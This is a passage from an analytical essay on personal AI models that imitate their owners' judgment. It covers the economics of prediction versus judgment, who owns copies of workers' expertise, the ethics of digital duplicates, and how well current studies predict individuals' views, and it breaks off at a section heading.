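Thinking Machines also disagrees with Gwern about how to deal with the slow step. It wants to make the step faster by replacing the text box and the long wait with models that people can interrupt and correct in live conversation. Gwern considers fast voice interfaces a distraction. He thinks a good guardian angel should already have the answer to any decision easy enough to make in a quick chat, and that the hard decisions that remain need time. He is probably right about the hard decisions for someone who wants to reason more. But people often discover what they think while talking, and they have fewer chances to do so if the system involves them only after it has drafted everything.

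The slowness of a person's own reasoning matters much less in private life, because the pressure to remove human reasoning from a decision comes from competition. A couple deciding whether to adopt a child can take a month without losing out to a competitor. If the point is for them to decide themselves, the month is not an obstacle.

### A self that has stopped growing

Even an owner with no rivals might stop developing. Om Malik, a technology journalist, raises this worry in *The Copy and the Guru*, published on his site om.co in May 2026, in response to executives who send AI copies of themselves to talk to other people. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, has a copy that can speak 74 languages, and he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it probably halves his work in the weeks when he uses it. Malik calls the copy "a monument to a self that stopped growing" and would prefer two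 minutes with Hoffman himself, because their conversation might go somewhere neither of them expected.

Malik has a personal model of his own, which runs on a small computer and can produce a fair imitation of what he might write. He won't let it represent him to other people, but he uses it to try out ideas and to see how his views have changed over the years. His complaint is therefore mainly about letting a model stand in for its owner, and his own use of one is some evidence that it can help its owner think.

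Continuous training answers part of his criticism, because a model that learns from every new log entry will change when its owner does. But it can only follow her, and if she reads and argues less because the model does it for her, the log will fill up with the model's drafts and her approvals of them, and next month's model will learn from those. Its match rate might then approach 100% simply because she had stopped changing. A commenter on Gwern's essay tries to avoid something like this by telling his models where he most needs opposition, and finds they flatter him less. He suspects most people don't know their own blind spots well enough to do the same.

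Gwern's principle of self-development is meant to prevent this, but it is an instruction to the owner, and nothing in the design makes her follow it. Whether a few hard questions a day would be enough depends partly on how long she spends on them. Five questions could take her less than a minute at ten seconds each, or two and a half hours at half an hour each, which is more concentrated thought than many people manage now.

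Whether a personal model extends its owner's reasoning also depends on what she did before she had it. A senior judge can decide difficult appeals because she spent years on routine cases, and Gwern can judge an essay in 160 minutes because he has written so many. A woman of 20 who began with a guardian angel would have no such experience, and her model would have little of her reasoning to imitate. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), to which Gwern links, describes a similar problem in industrial control rooms, where automation leaves operators with the hardest tasks while depriving them of practice.

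The design allows for growth, because the number of questions falls only while the work stays the same. Gwern expects owners to keep giving their models new kinds of work. An owner who wrote only about tax would soon have very little left to do. If she then took up the history of medicine, she would again have dozens of questions a day to answer, and at first she would have to read a good deal to answer any of them.

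## What a person's judgment is worth to others once it can be copied

A person can decide how much of her reasoning to hand to a model trained on her thinking, but her employer, readers and friends may also be able to ask the model instead of her. They have less reason than she does to mind if she stops working things out herself, because she gets most of the understanding and skill that come from doing so, while an employer usually pays for the answer.

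Some economists expected AI to make human judgment more valuable. Their argument is good, but it depends on an assumption that would no longer hold if a person had a good personal model.

### Why cheap prediction can make judgment worth more

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) treats recent AI as a technology that lets people make predictions with fewer resources. Prediction here means using information one has to produce information one lacks, and judgment means working out how good or bad each possible result would be. A bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent needs a prediction of how likely fraud is. It also needs to judge how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief, which takes someone time and effort.

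Their model has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action yields a return of S in either state. The risky action yields either R, which is more than S, or r, which is less. In each state it yields R with probability v, but the decision-maker doesn't know whether it will yield R or r until she has used her judgment.

Suppose a newspaper has to print its front page before an election result is known, and the government is equally likely to win or lose. (The figures are invented.) A plain headline is worth 80 to the paper either way. A mocking cartoon of the prime minister would be worth 100 if it suited the occasion and 0 if it was cruel or silly. Only the editor can tell which, and she has to think separately about a prime minister who has just won and one who has just lost. In each case there is a 50% chance that the cartoon would suit, and each bout of thinking costs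 her effort worth 4. (In the published model the cost is delay, but effort makes the sums easier.)

If nobody can predict the result, she should print the cartoon only if it would suit both outcomes, which has a 25% chance. Thinking therefore raises the expected value from 80 to 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 80 = 85. But she has to consider one outcome, and half of the time the other as well, and this effort subtracts 6 on average. That leaves 79, so she does better to print the plain headline without thinking about the cartoon.

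Now suppose an AI can predict the result with certainty. The editor has to consider only the outcome that will happen, and the paper can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 − 4 = 86. The prediction and her judgment together add 6, but neither would have helped alone, because an unexamined cartoon is worth only 50 on average and her judgment wasn't worth the effort without the prediction.

Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. In the model, prediction and judgment are complements unless judging is very hard or very easy. If it is very hard, nobody does it even with a perfect prediction. If it is very easy, the editor can work out every case in advance, so they have less need to predict which one will arise.

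The value of a person's judgment also depends on its kind, as the same economists showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Without good predictions, people mostly choose the safe option, so the most useful adviser is one who spots a hidden opportunity that would justify a risk. With good predictions, people take more risks and benefit more from an adviser who spots a hidden drawback. Their later paper *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* deals with a different ability to recognise opportunities, which is noticing that something is worth starting or improving rather than finding an extra advantage in an option already being considered. Its conclusion that this ability always complements tools that help people think therefore only seems to contradict the earlier result.

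### When the machine learns the judgment

All of this assumes that only people can judge. In 2019 Agrawal and his co-authors defended this assumption by saying that, apart from some rudimentary experiments, an AI had no way to work out what people want. But a personal model of the editor predicts what she would want.

The 2018 paper had already raised this possibility at its end. Whenever a person overrules a machine because she sees a hidden cost, her intervention becomes data. After enough interventions, the machine may be able to predict when she would object, and its predictions then start to replace her judgment. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* describes how this worked with driving. Engineers could not write a rule for every situation on the road, so they collected data from millions of miles of human driving and trained an AI to predict what a human driver would do.

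Suppose the newspaper's owner has a model trained on the editor's last twenty years of front pages, and asking it costs next to nothing. Assume that she is always right, and that the model matches her verdict with probability q whichever way she would decide. If the owner simply follows the model, he can expect

0.5 × (100q + 80(1 − q)) + 0.5 × 80q = 40 + 50q

He gets 86 by asking the editor. A perfect copy of her raises that to 90 because nobody has to do the thinking, but a copy that matches her 90% of the time gives him 85.

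He can do better still by using both. If the 90% copy rejects the cartoons it predicts the editor would reject, and she checks only the rest, the expected value is 87 after allowing for her effort. With these figures, he should ignore a copy that matches her less than 80% of the time, use one as a filter between 80% and 95%, and rely on one alone above 95%.

The editor's pay could fall long before the copy is good enough to replace her. With a forecast but no copy, the owner would pay her up to 10 for each decision, because her verdict raises the expected value from 80 to 90. Once he has the 90% copy, her checking raises it only from 85 to 89, so he would pay at most 4. Her pay could therefore fall by more than half, although she would still have half as much work to do.

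A company has tried something like this filter. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes copies of the salespeople at a firm that sells to other businesses, each made by fitting a statistical formula to one salesperson's past prices. In a field experiment and in simulations, combining a salesperson with her copy could earn higher profits than using either alone. She could respond to things about a customer that nobody had managed to code, while the copy applied her pricing rules more consistently than she did, presumably because mood and fatigue did not affect it.

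Agrawal and colleagues expect rare events to limit this kind of copying. Even an editor with twenty years of front pages has covered only a handful of general elections, so a machine trained on her decisions would have to guess from what she did on ordinary days. Privacy is another limit, because a machine can't learn from decisions it never sees. They also point out that the machine needs a willing human trainer, and that workers have good reason to sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them.

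### Who keeps the copy

Whether the editor should want to sabotage her copy depends on who will own it. A perfect copy is worth 10 to the newspaper each time it decides about a cartoon. If the editor owns the copy, she can charge up to 10 for an answer that takes her no effort, whereas before she could clear at most 6. She can also sell answers to other newspapers the same evening. If the newspaper owns it, the newspaper keeps the 10, even after she has left. If a software company owns it, the company can charge the newspaper up to 10 and leave neither the newspaper nor the editor better off.

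Owning the copy would protect her only while other people's judgment was a poor substitute for hers. If twenty equally good editors offered copies, the price of an answer would fall towards the cost of running the software, and most of the gain would go to buyers.

In practice, workers often don't own the copies of their judgment. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out that Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, owned his notebook, whereas an assistant at work usually runs on systems that the employer controls. They describe a customer support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for someone in hardship. The system logs her correction, and reviewers turn it into an example of a good answer. Developers can then use that example to train an add-on to the AI model,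 which they build into the assistant's next version.

While a worker's correction is still a separate piece of text, the company can delete it or give her a copy. Once it has been used to adjust the model's weights, nobody can reliably separate out her contribution. A contract that promises to return workers' contributions when they leave may therefore be impossible to carry out by then. Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording who contributed what as it is written, keeping transferable know-how separate from client information, and setting up an exit procedure in advance. They don't claim that the worker should own everything, since the employer paid for the work and has duties to its clients.

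Many workers contribute to a pooled system that doesn't imitate any one of them. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. Customers and newcomers probably benefited, but it is less clear what the best workers got in return for teaching everyone else their methods.

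Chinese workers have been arguing about software that copies individual people. Caixin Global (2026) reports on "colleague.skill", an open-source program that takes in a worker's digital footprint and mimics how they work. It also reports that training their AI replacement is now an implicit part of the job for many people. Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company and found that her real task was teaching an AI to write with a human feel, which was often slower than writing the scripts herself.

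Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese (2026) that tacit knowledge (know-how that people can use but find hard to put into words) should in principle belong to the workers who develop it on the job, and that employment contracts should define who may use it. If Ekelhart and colleagues are right about separability, workers and employers need to agree on this before the training starts. Refusing to take part is a poor alternative because it may mean giving up tools that colleagues now use at work.

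Mark Zuckerberg is in a stronger position, since he runs the company that is copying him. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was building a photorealistic AI character of him, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*. According to unnamed sources, Meta was training the character on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about company strategy, and he was helping to train and test it. The character could talk with employees and give them feedback, so that they might feel more connected to him. The project was at an early stage, and it was separate from a "CEO agent" meant to help Zuckerberg do his own job, for example by finding information quickly.

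The character would mainly supply more of Zuckerberg's attention, which is scarce for anyone in his job. The report doesn't suggest that it would make decisions. The 2018 paper gives a reason an executive might accept such a copy even if it is worse than he is. If he judges each matter less well when he takes on more of them, he does best to concentrate on those where his judgment adds most and leave the rest to the machine, including some he would have handled better.

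When the AI copy of Zuckerberg is wrong, much of the harm falls on his staff. An engineer who drops a feature after negative feedback from the copy is following Zuckerberg's judgment only if he would have disliked the feature too, and she may not feel free to ask him. She also has less control than he does over any AI copy of herself. According to *When workers become 'skills'*, Meta has been recording its employees' clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI systems.

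### What readers want from a writer

Readers can replace a writer more easily than an employer can replace an employee, because they can just stop reading him. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses his own position in *Writing For The AIs*, an essay about people who write partly so that AI systems will learn from them. When he asks GPT about a subject that interests him, it sometimes refers him to one of his own old posts. If it sends the next thousand people there too, he will count that as good work, but "good work with a time limit". For now, AI systems depend on him to review the evidence on a topic and summarise it well. He expects them to do this equally well without him in a few years. They won't need to imitate him, because a reader who wants to know whether a drug works may not care who reviewed the trials.

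He is no more hopeful about persuading AI systems of his opinions. If an AI averages everything written about religion, his argument for atheism will count for very little. If it thinks the question through for itself, it may soon get far beyond anything he could add. He sees some appeal in the idea that an AI able to model him might shift towards his values, but he is uneasy about imposing them on people in the distant future. He also doubts that a whole writing career is the best way to record them, when a short list of moral opinions might do. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that judgment will keep its value once prediction is easy, because even values that are hard to work out may fit on one page.

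He hates it when an AI imitates his style, because it reproduces the quirks he likes least. He doesn't see the use of a better imitation either, since an AI could use whatever makes his style good without pretending to be him. Some readers would disagree, because they follow a writer for years and want to know what he in particular thinks of the news. A copy could satisfy them if they don't mind that he isn't there. Zuckerberg's staff might want a copy of him for a similar reason, but friends usually do mind that the person is absent.

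### Whether scarcity makes a person valuable

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024) whether copying people makes them less valuable. They use "digital duplicate" for any partial artificial recreation of a real person, including a personal model. They start from the common view that a person's scarcity makes their life more valuable. If so, AI that makes people less scarce threatens their value. Danaher and Nyholm think the threat is plausible at first sight, but they weigh it against the view that scarcity is a tragedy. A gifted surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, and the other patients would be better off if she were less scarce.

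Danaher and Nyholm separate two forms of scarcity. Instrumental scarcity is a person's inability to serve many ends at once, or an unlimited number over time. Intrinsic scarcity is each person's uniqueness, regardless of how useful they are to anyone. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) quotes their example of a conjoined twin who sees and experiences many of the same things as you do. If you died, your twin still could not replace you. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity, with widely varying effects on value, but do not reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it.

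The example of the newspaper editor shows why the instrumental effects vary. Suppose she can advise one paper a night, and her judgment contributes 10 units of value. A perfect copy that advises a hundred papers in the same position contributes 1,000, but none of them will pay much for an evening of her own time. Her judgment has become more useful in total, but she has become easier to do without. "Less valuable" describes only the second change, and neither figure measures her worth as a person.

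Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, rejects the argument. He agrees that, if true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology because duplicating people is so simple, but he concludes that it has no support. It is easy to find cases where scarcity adds no value. A bad painting is no better for being the only one of its kind, and parents don't value their first child less when they have a second. Sweeney, in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, argues that avatars cannot make people less scarce, but that using them can still undermine the value of human uniqueness.

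In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* (2024), a reply to Lundgren and to Voinea and colleagues, Nyholm describes the original question as how duplicates might be seen as affecting people's value, both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. A claim about how people's value is seen is easier to defend than the claim that copying lowers it. An employer who has a copy of an employee may well come to see her as replaceable, and treat her that way, even if he is wrong about her worth.

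Voinea and colleagues add relational scarcity, the limits on how many relationships a person can maintain and how deep they can be. Copies could ease the limit on numbers. An influencer's followers could talk to her duplicate, and she might spend the time saved on her closest friends. But the authors think a relationship is valuable in itself only if both people live through it. If a man's copy chats with his friend Eve, he hasn't shared the experience and may not even know what they discussed, and Eve has been talking to something that isn't him, however accurate the copy is.

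They are less strict about what is merely useful. Someone with a lonely grandparent abroad could let a copy keep the grandparent company between video calls and send back a summary of each day's conversation. They admit that this might not be ideal, but think it could be better than some alternatives. One alternative is calling more often, which the copy might make less likely.

*Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity* (Lange, 2025) extends the dispute to groups. A cultural community could use duplicates to spread its traditions more widely, but Lange warns that they might misrepresent it, because they lack the lived experience that holds its members together. A board with missing members could use duplicates to keep making decisions, but he thinks relying on them too much would erode trust and the collaboration that makes a board good at its job.

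His worry is easiest to see in a vote. Suppose four of a board's seven members send copies, and each copy votes exactly as its owner would have voted when the meeting began. If those four members favoured a merger beforehand, the three people in the room can't stop it, however good their arguments are. Copies that responded to argument would avoid this, but the absent members would then have to defend a decision without having heard the discussion that led to it.

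## How accurately current systems predict an individual's views

Published scores for how well AI models predict an individual's views range from under 50% to nearly 90%. Much of that spread comes from what researchers asked and how they scored the answers, so a percentage alone is a poor guide to how far someone should trust a model of herself.

### How researchers score a model

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the person. Suppose it agrees with a woman on 68 of 100 survey questions. That sounds poor, but people don't agree perfectly with themselves either. If she takes the survey again two weeks later and repeats only 80 of her answers, it seems harsh to expect the model to do better than she does. Researchers therefore often divide the model's agreement by hers:

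68% / 80% = 85%

This result is usually called normalised accuracy, and it is easy to misread. The model still got 32 of the 100 questions wrong, and much of the 85% may have nothing to do with her. Suppose a program that always picks the most popular answer would agree with her on 60 questions. Its normalised accuracy would be 75%, although it has no information about her. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and her own consistency the model closes. Here the gap is 20 points, from 60 to 80, and the model's score of 68 closes 8 of them, or 40%.

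A model can also score higher than her own consistency. If she has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten, her two sets of answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always gave her settled view would agree with 90% of her answers, so its normalised accuracy would be about 110%. A model that only matches her consistency may therefore still be wrong about a good many of her views.

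Many surveys ask people to answer on a scale, and researchers usually give a model partial credit for a close answer. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) divide the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the model scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. This method gives fairly high scores even to uninformative guesses. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that answers 4 for everybody will score 0.71 on average.

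Researchers can detect such a program by measuring correlation. For each question, they check whether the people who gave higher answers than others also have models that gave higher answers than other models. A correlation of 1 means that the models' answers rise exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. The program that always answers 4 gets no credit, because it never distinguishes one person from another. But a model that places everyone two points too high can still have a perfect correlation, so a reader needs both figures.

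The correlation also depends on whether it is calculated across questions or across people. Peng and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier study compared each person's answers with her model's across many questions, instead of comparing many people on one question. Comparing across questions produces much higher figures. Most people trust doctors more than politicians, for example, so a model can match the pattern in one person's answers fairly well just by giving typical answers.

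### Predicting answers to surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier study and the most encouraging one. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each on their life story and their opinions about society. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

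The 2024 version reported a normalised accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than the GPT-4o they used earlier, and added simple baselines. The raw figures below are theirs and cover 150 questions. The other two columns show the results of the calculations described above.

| Information about the person | Raw agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap covered |
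|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Simulations based on age, race, politics and similar facts were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview clearly improved accuracy, and the researchers confirmed that it did so by making the answers more individual. For 200 participants, they compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64% and agreement with the person rose to 73%.

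Changing the model seems to have mattered much less. Normalised accuracy with the interview rose from 85% in the 2024 version to 87% in the new one, although the two versions may not score exactly the same questions. If the comparison is roughly fair, these simulations are limited more by a lack of information about the person than by the model's intelligence.

More of the same information doesn't help much, though. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but not the participants' way of speaking, it fell to 68.7%. So the model relied almost entirely on the content of what people said.

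Park and colleagues raised the score to 75.2% by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it was later tested on. That is useful to a polling company, but it doesn't help someone who wants her model to answer a question that nobody has yet put to a thousand people.

The simulations did poorly at predicting choices in economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey answers missed participants' choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. The simulations picked the option that earned the most money too often. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values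 people express but not how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. A model built from someone's essays would presumably have the same weakness.

(Three of the authors have founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.)

Peng and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They used a public dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Several of the same researchers had earlier tested models on this dataset and found a normalised accuracy of 88%, but they had not compared the full models with models given only demographic facts. So Peng's team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes,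 such as attitudes to companies that use algorithms to hire staff and willingness to share misinformation.

With all 500 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, the models scored 0.748 on the partial-credit scale. With 14 demographic facts they scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse. With no personal information they scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people averaged 0.20 with the full information, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 means that the models' answers account for 4% of the variation between people, since that share is the square of the correlation. The earlier answers therefore added some information about the individual, but very little.

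The two studies can both be right, because they asked about different kinds of subjects. The General Social Survey covers subjects that most people have discussed for years. According to Park and colleagues, participants directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions during their interviews, and said enough to infer the answers to about another four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues asked for reactions to unfamiliar material, and 279 of their original questions came from personality tests, which provide little evidence of anyone's opinion of hiring algorithms.

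The owner of a personal model mostly cares about questions that are new to her, so Peng and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to what she can expect. But those results may understate how accurate her model would be. People can be inconsistent when they react to something for the first time, which would lower the correlation however good the models were. Peng and colleagues also used older models than the one in Park and colleagues' rerun.

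*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports results that seem more encouraging. The researchers modelled 500 members of a large German household panel, using three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each simulation received up to 766 of a person's answers and predicted some of the 183 answers withheld from it. The best accuracy was 78.8%, again with partial credit, and the best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure of Peng and colleagues. In one comparison, including the personal answers raised the same model's score by 10.8 points.

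But only seven of the 183 held-back questions (3.8%) concerned attitudes, values or personality. The others covered subjects such as jobs, housing, income and migration. The researchers split the questions at random, so a simulation asked about one detail of a person's employment could usually draw on other details of it. The method is a good way to fill gaps in a company's customer records, which is the use Kinzinger and Hartmann have in mind. The result shows that language models can make sensible inferences from a long list of facts, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can predict opinions.

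Their figures show that accuracy can fail to reflect most of an improvement in prediction. As the simulations received more information about each person, accuracy rose by an average of 5 points while the correlation rose by 0.22.

A smaller study suggests that a few of a person's earlier judgments are more useful for predicting similar judgments than facts about the person are. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier panel study in which 301 young smokers each rated ten messages about quitting. They used a five-point scale to rate each message's quality and how much it would help someone cope with a craving or give up. The best models given 23 facts about a smoker's background, smoking and state of mind, but none of the smoker's ratings, predicted the exact rating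 at most 39% of the time. Adding seven of the smoker's own ratings raised this to between 45% and 49% for the other three messages. An AI might therefore predict someone's view of a new tax fairly well if she has a long record of opinions on tax, but it should do less well on a subject she has never discussed.

### People who are not average

All these figures are averages, which can hide a model's failures on some people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, the questionnaire study in which models scored well by guessing what most people would say, shows this most clearly. The researchers took Facebook posts by 125 users, typically fewer than 900 words each, and had four models fill in a 60-question personality test as each user would. They then compared the results with the users' real scores for five traits.

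*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports that GPT-4 predicted users' openness, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, with an average error of 0.50 on a five-point scale when given one question per prompt. Scores drawn at random from the general population had an average error of 0.68. But most of these users were very open, so a model could do well by treating nearly everyone as open. GPT-4's error was only about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models had a lower average error, 0.47, without being given any of the users' posts.

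This study used old models and very little text, so it doesn't show that a current model with ten years of someone's diaries would do equally badly. Its method is still worth using. Ordinary opinions are easy to predict accurately, so a person who holds them has little reason to want a model of herself. The people most likely to build one are essayists, researchers and others who think their views are distinctive. If they are right, the average score for a survey panel probably overstates how accurately a model will predict their views.

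### Sounding like someone

Surveys record only which answer a person chose, so it seems natural to look at what a model writes. The largest such test is the benchmark in *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 5,687 items, each about a different message history or speech. The items come from Chinese microblogs, the messaging service Telegram and characters in eight novels. The model reads the history, then picks the person's real reply to a new message from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

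The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose correctly 76.2% of the time on average, with 90% accuracy on the novels but only 54% on the microblogs. The novels are old and freely available online, so they were probably in the model's training data, and another AI model wrote the wrong options for them. The wrong options for the microblogs were other people's real replies to similar posts, so they better test whether a model can tell one person from another.

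Du and colleagues also label each item with the abilities it tests, including consistency of opinion and logical reasoning. Models did comparatively well on opinion and badly on tone and on remembering facts about the person, which is mildly encouraging if conclusions matter more than style. But an item gets the reasoning label if the person's real reply involved any reasoning, and social media replies seldom involve much. When the models had to write the reply, the best score was 48.5%.

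On a sample of 50 microblog items, GPT-5 scored 60%, while three human annotators averaged 64%. The annotators were strangers who had read the same short history as the model, so a long-time friend might have done much better.

In the best-known test with expert judges, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without discarding bad ones. Twenty-five experts on his work then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts,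 and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

It is impressive that a model of that age fooled specialists about half the time. But the experts were choosing the answer that sounded most like Dennett, and an answer can sound like him while disagreeing with what he actually said. Dennett had also been publishing for half a century, so the model may often have been restating positions he had already defended in print.

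Gwern believes that imitation has become worse since 2020. His impression is that GPT-3 understood him better then than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026, even though he describes the newer model as a hundred times bigger and it has had access to millions more tokens of his writing. He blames the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, because it pushes every answer towards one polite, cautious personality.

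He ran no test, and people tend to remember the first machine that surprised them as better than it was. But some independent evidence supports him. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite Psych-201, a 2026 benchmark based on psychological experiments. Tests with it showed that such training makes models behave less like people, and that telling a chat model to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of what individuals would do.

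Park and colleagues' results limit how much this can explain, because Claude Opus 5.5 is an assistant of this sort and still made good use of an interview. Perhaps assistant training harms a model's imitation of someone's voice more than its estimate of their opinions. If so, Gwern's complaint and Park's scores are compatible, and how much a model sounds like its owner is a poor guide to how well it predicts her opinions.

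### Predicting an answer and extrapolating an argument

The match rate that matters for redundancy is between the model's answers and a person's considered views, and none of these scores quite measures that. Park's participants took a median of 55 minutes to answer more than 220 survey and personality questions, or about 15 seconds a question, so a model that predicts those answers well is predicting first reactions.

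A survey answer also leaves out most of what a person works out when she thinks. Suppose a councillor has to decide whether to ban cars from her town centre. In a survey she would tick "in favour", and a model could predict that from her party and her cycling to work. After considering the question for two weeks, she might favour a ban only on weekdays and only once the buses run later, mainly because of what she learned about ambulance times. The prediction "in favour" would still count as correct, but it would be almost useless to her in a council debate because it leaves out her conditions and reasons.

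A model that extrapolated her argument would have to predict which facts she would look for, which would persuade her and where she would stop. If her conclusion depended on five separate judgments, and the model had an independent 73% chance of matching each, it would match all five only 0.73^5 = 21% of the time. A good score on single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict a chain of judgments. The 21% isn't an estimate of how often the model would reach her conclusion, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and people often reach the same conclusion by different routes.

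Even for single questions, 73% accuracy is too low for most purposes. By the threshold formula given earlier, relying on such a model would be worthwhile only if the value of the effort saved, minus any process value, exceeded 27% of the view's value.

In their project at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, Evans and colleagues came closer to studying considered judgment by giving volunteers up to eight minutes per question. FHI explained in its summary that AI was already good at imitating quick, intuitive judgments, but that a judge should not decide a case with a snap decision.

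The methods FHI compared were quite unlike a personal model. One family, collaborative filtering, infers a person's judgments from those of people who have agreed with her before, much as a website recommends films. These programs didn't read anything the volunteers had written. Even with the better data that FHI said it needed, they would have predicted a person's judgments without any account of how she reached them.

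### A sealed test

The essayist who felt that he was talking to his future self could test whether he was. The model's answers would be sealed before he saw them, and he would work through the same questions himself and then compare his answers with the model's.

Suppose the councillor wants to test a personal model in this way. Her colleagues draw up a list of questions that matter to her, that she has never written about, and that would each take her several days to settle. Someone else puts the questions to her model and seals its answers. That person also collects sealed answers from the same underlying model without her writing, from the same model given only her age, job and party, and from a close friend who tries to predict her answers. Without these comparisons, nobody could tell whether a good score came from her writing or from most councillors giving the same answers.

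She then works through the questions without AI and writes down her conclusion, her main reasons and what would change her mind. Two people who know her thinking well compare each sealed answer with hers, in random order and without being told where it came from. They judge whether it reaches the same conclusion, gives the same main reason and makes the same exceptions. Ideally, somebody would first rewrite all the answers in the same flat prose so that the judges aren't swayed by an answer that merely sounds like her. The bullet-point experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that this would remove little besides style.

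Gwern argues that public benchmarks can't measure whether a model understands what one person wants, and that the only meaningful test is to have that person score the model over time. One of his ideas is to invite questions from his readers and either endorse or edit the model's answers. This would show whether he likes the answers, but not what he would have concluded alone, because reading the model's answer first could change his conclusion. Readers' questions would still be an excellent source for the sealed test, since he couldn't choose ones he had already partly answered.

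If the personal model and the generic one agree on 30 out of 40 questions, only the other 10 can show whether her writing added anything. The organisers could run both models on a longer list and keep mainly the questions on which the models differ. That would make the test more sensitive, but the personal model's score would no longer represent the questions she would normally ask, so the organisers should report results separately for questions on which the models agree and those on which they differ.

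The test would also be slow, especially for the decisions where accuracy matters most. A model with a true match rate of 90% would have slightly less than a 5% chance of matching her 29 times in a row (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). So to be reasonably confident that the rate is above 90%, she would need 29 matches without a miss, or a longer run with a few misses. At two weeks a question, 29 questions would take more than a year. When her view is worth a hundred times the effort of forming it, the formula requires a rate above 99%. To be equally confident of that, she would need 299 matches in a row, which would take eleven and a half years, and by then both she and the model would have changed. Easier questions would go faster, but the results would mainly show how well the model handles easy questions.

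## Whether there is a settled conclusion to forecast

A sealed test compares the model's answers with the conclusions its owner reaches alone, so it relies on each question having one conclusion she would reach. If she would have decided differently after reading the same two articles in the other order, a mismatch may not be an error in the model, and a match may be partly luck. The redundancy argument also relies on this, and on her conclusion staying the same if she heard the forecast before doing the thinking.

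### Preferences that people construct as they answer

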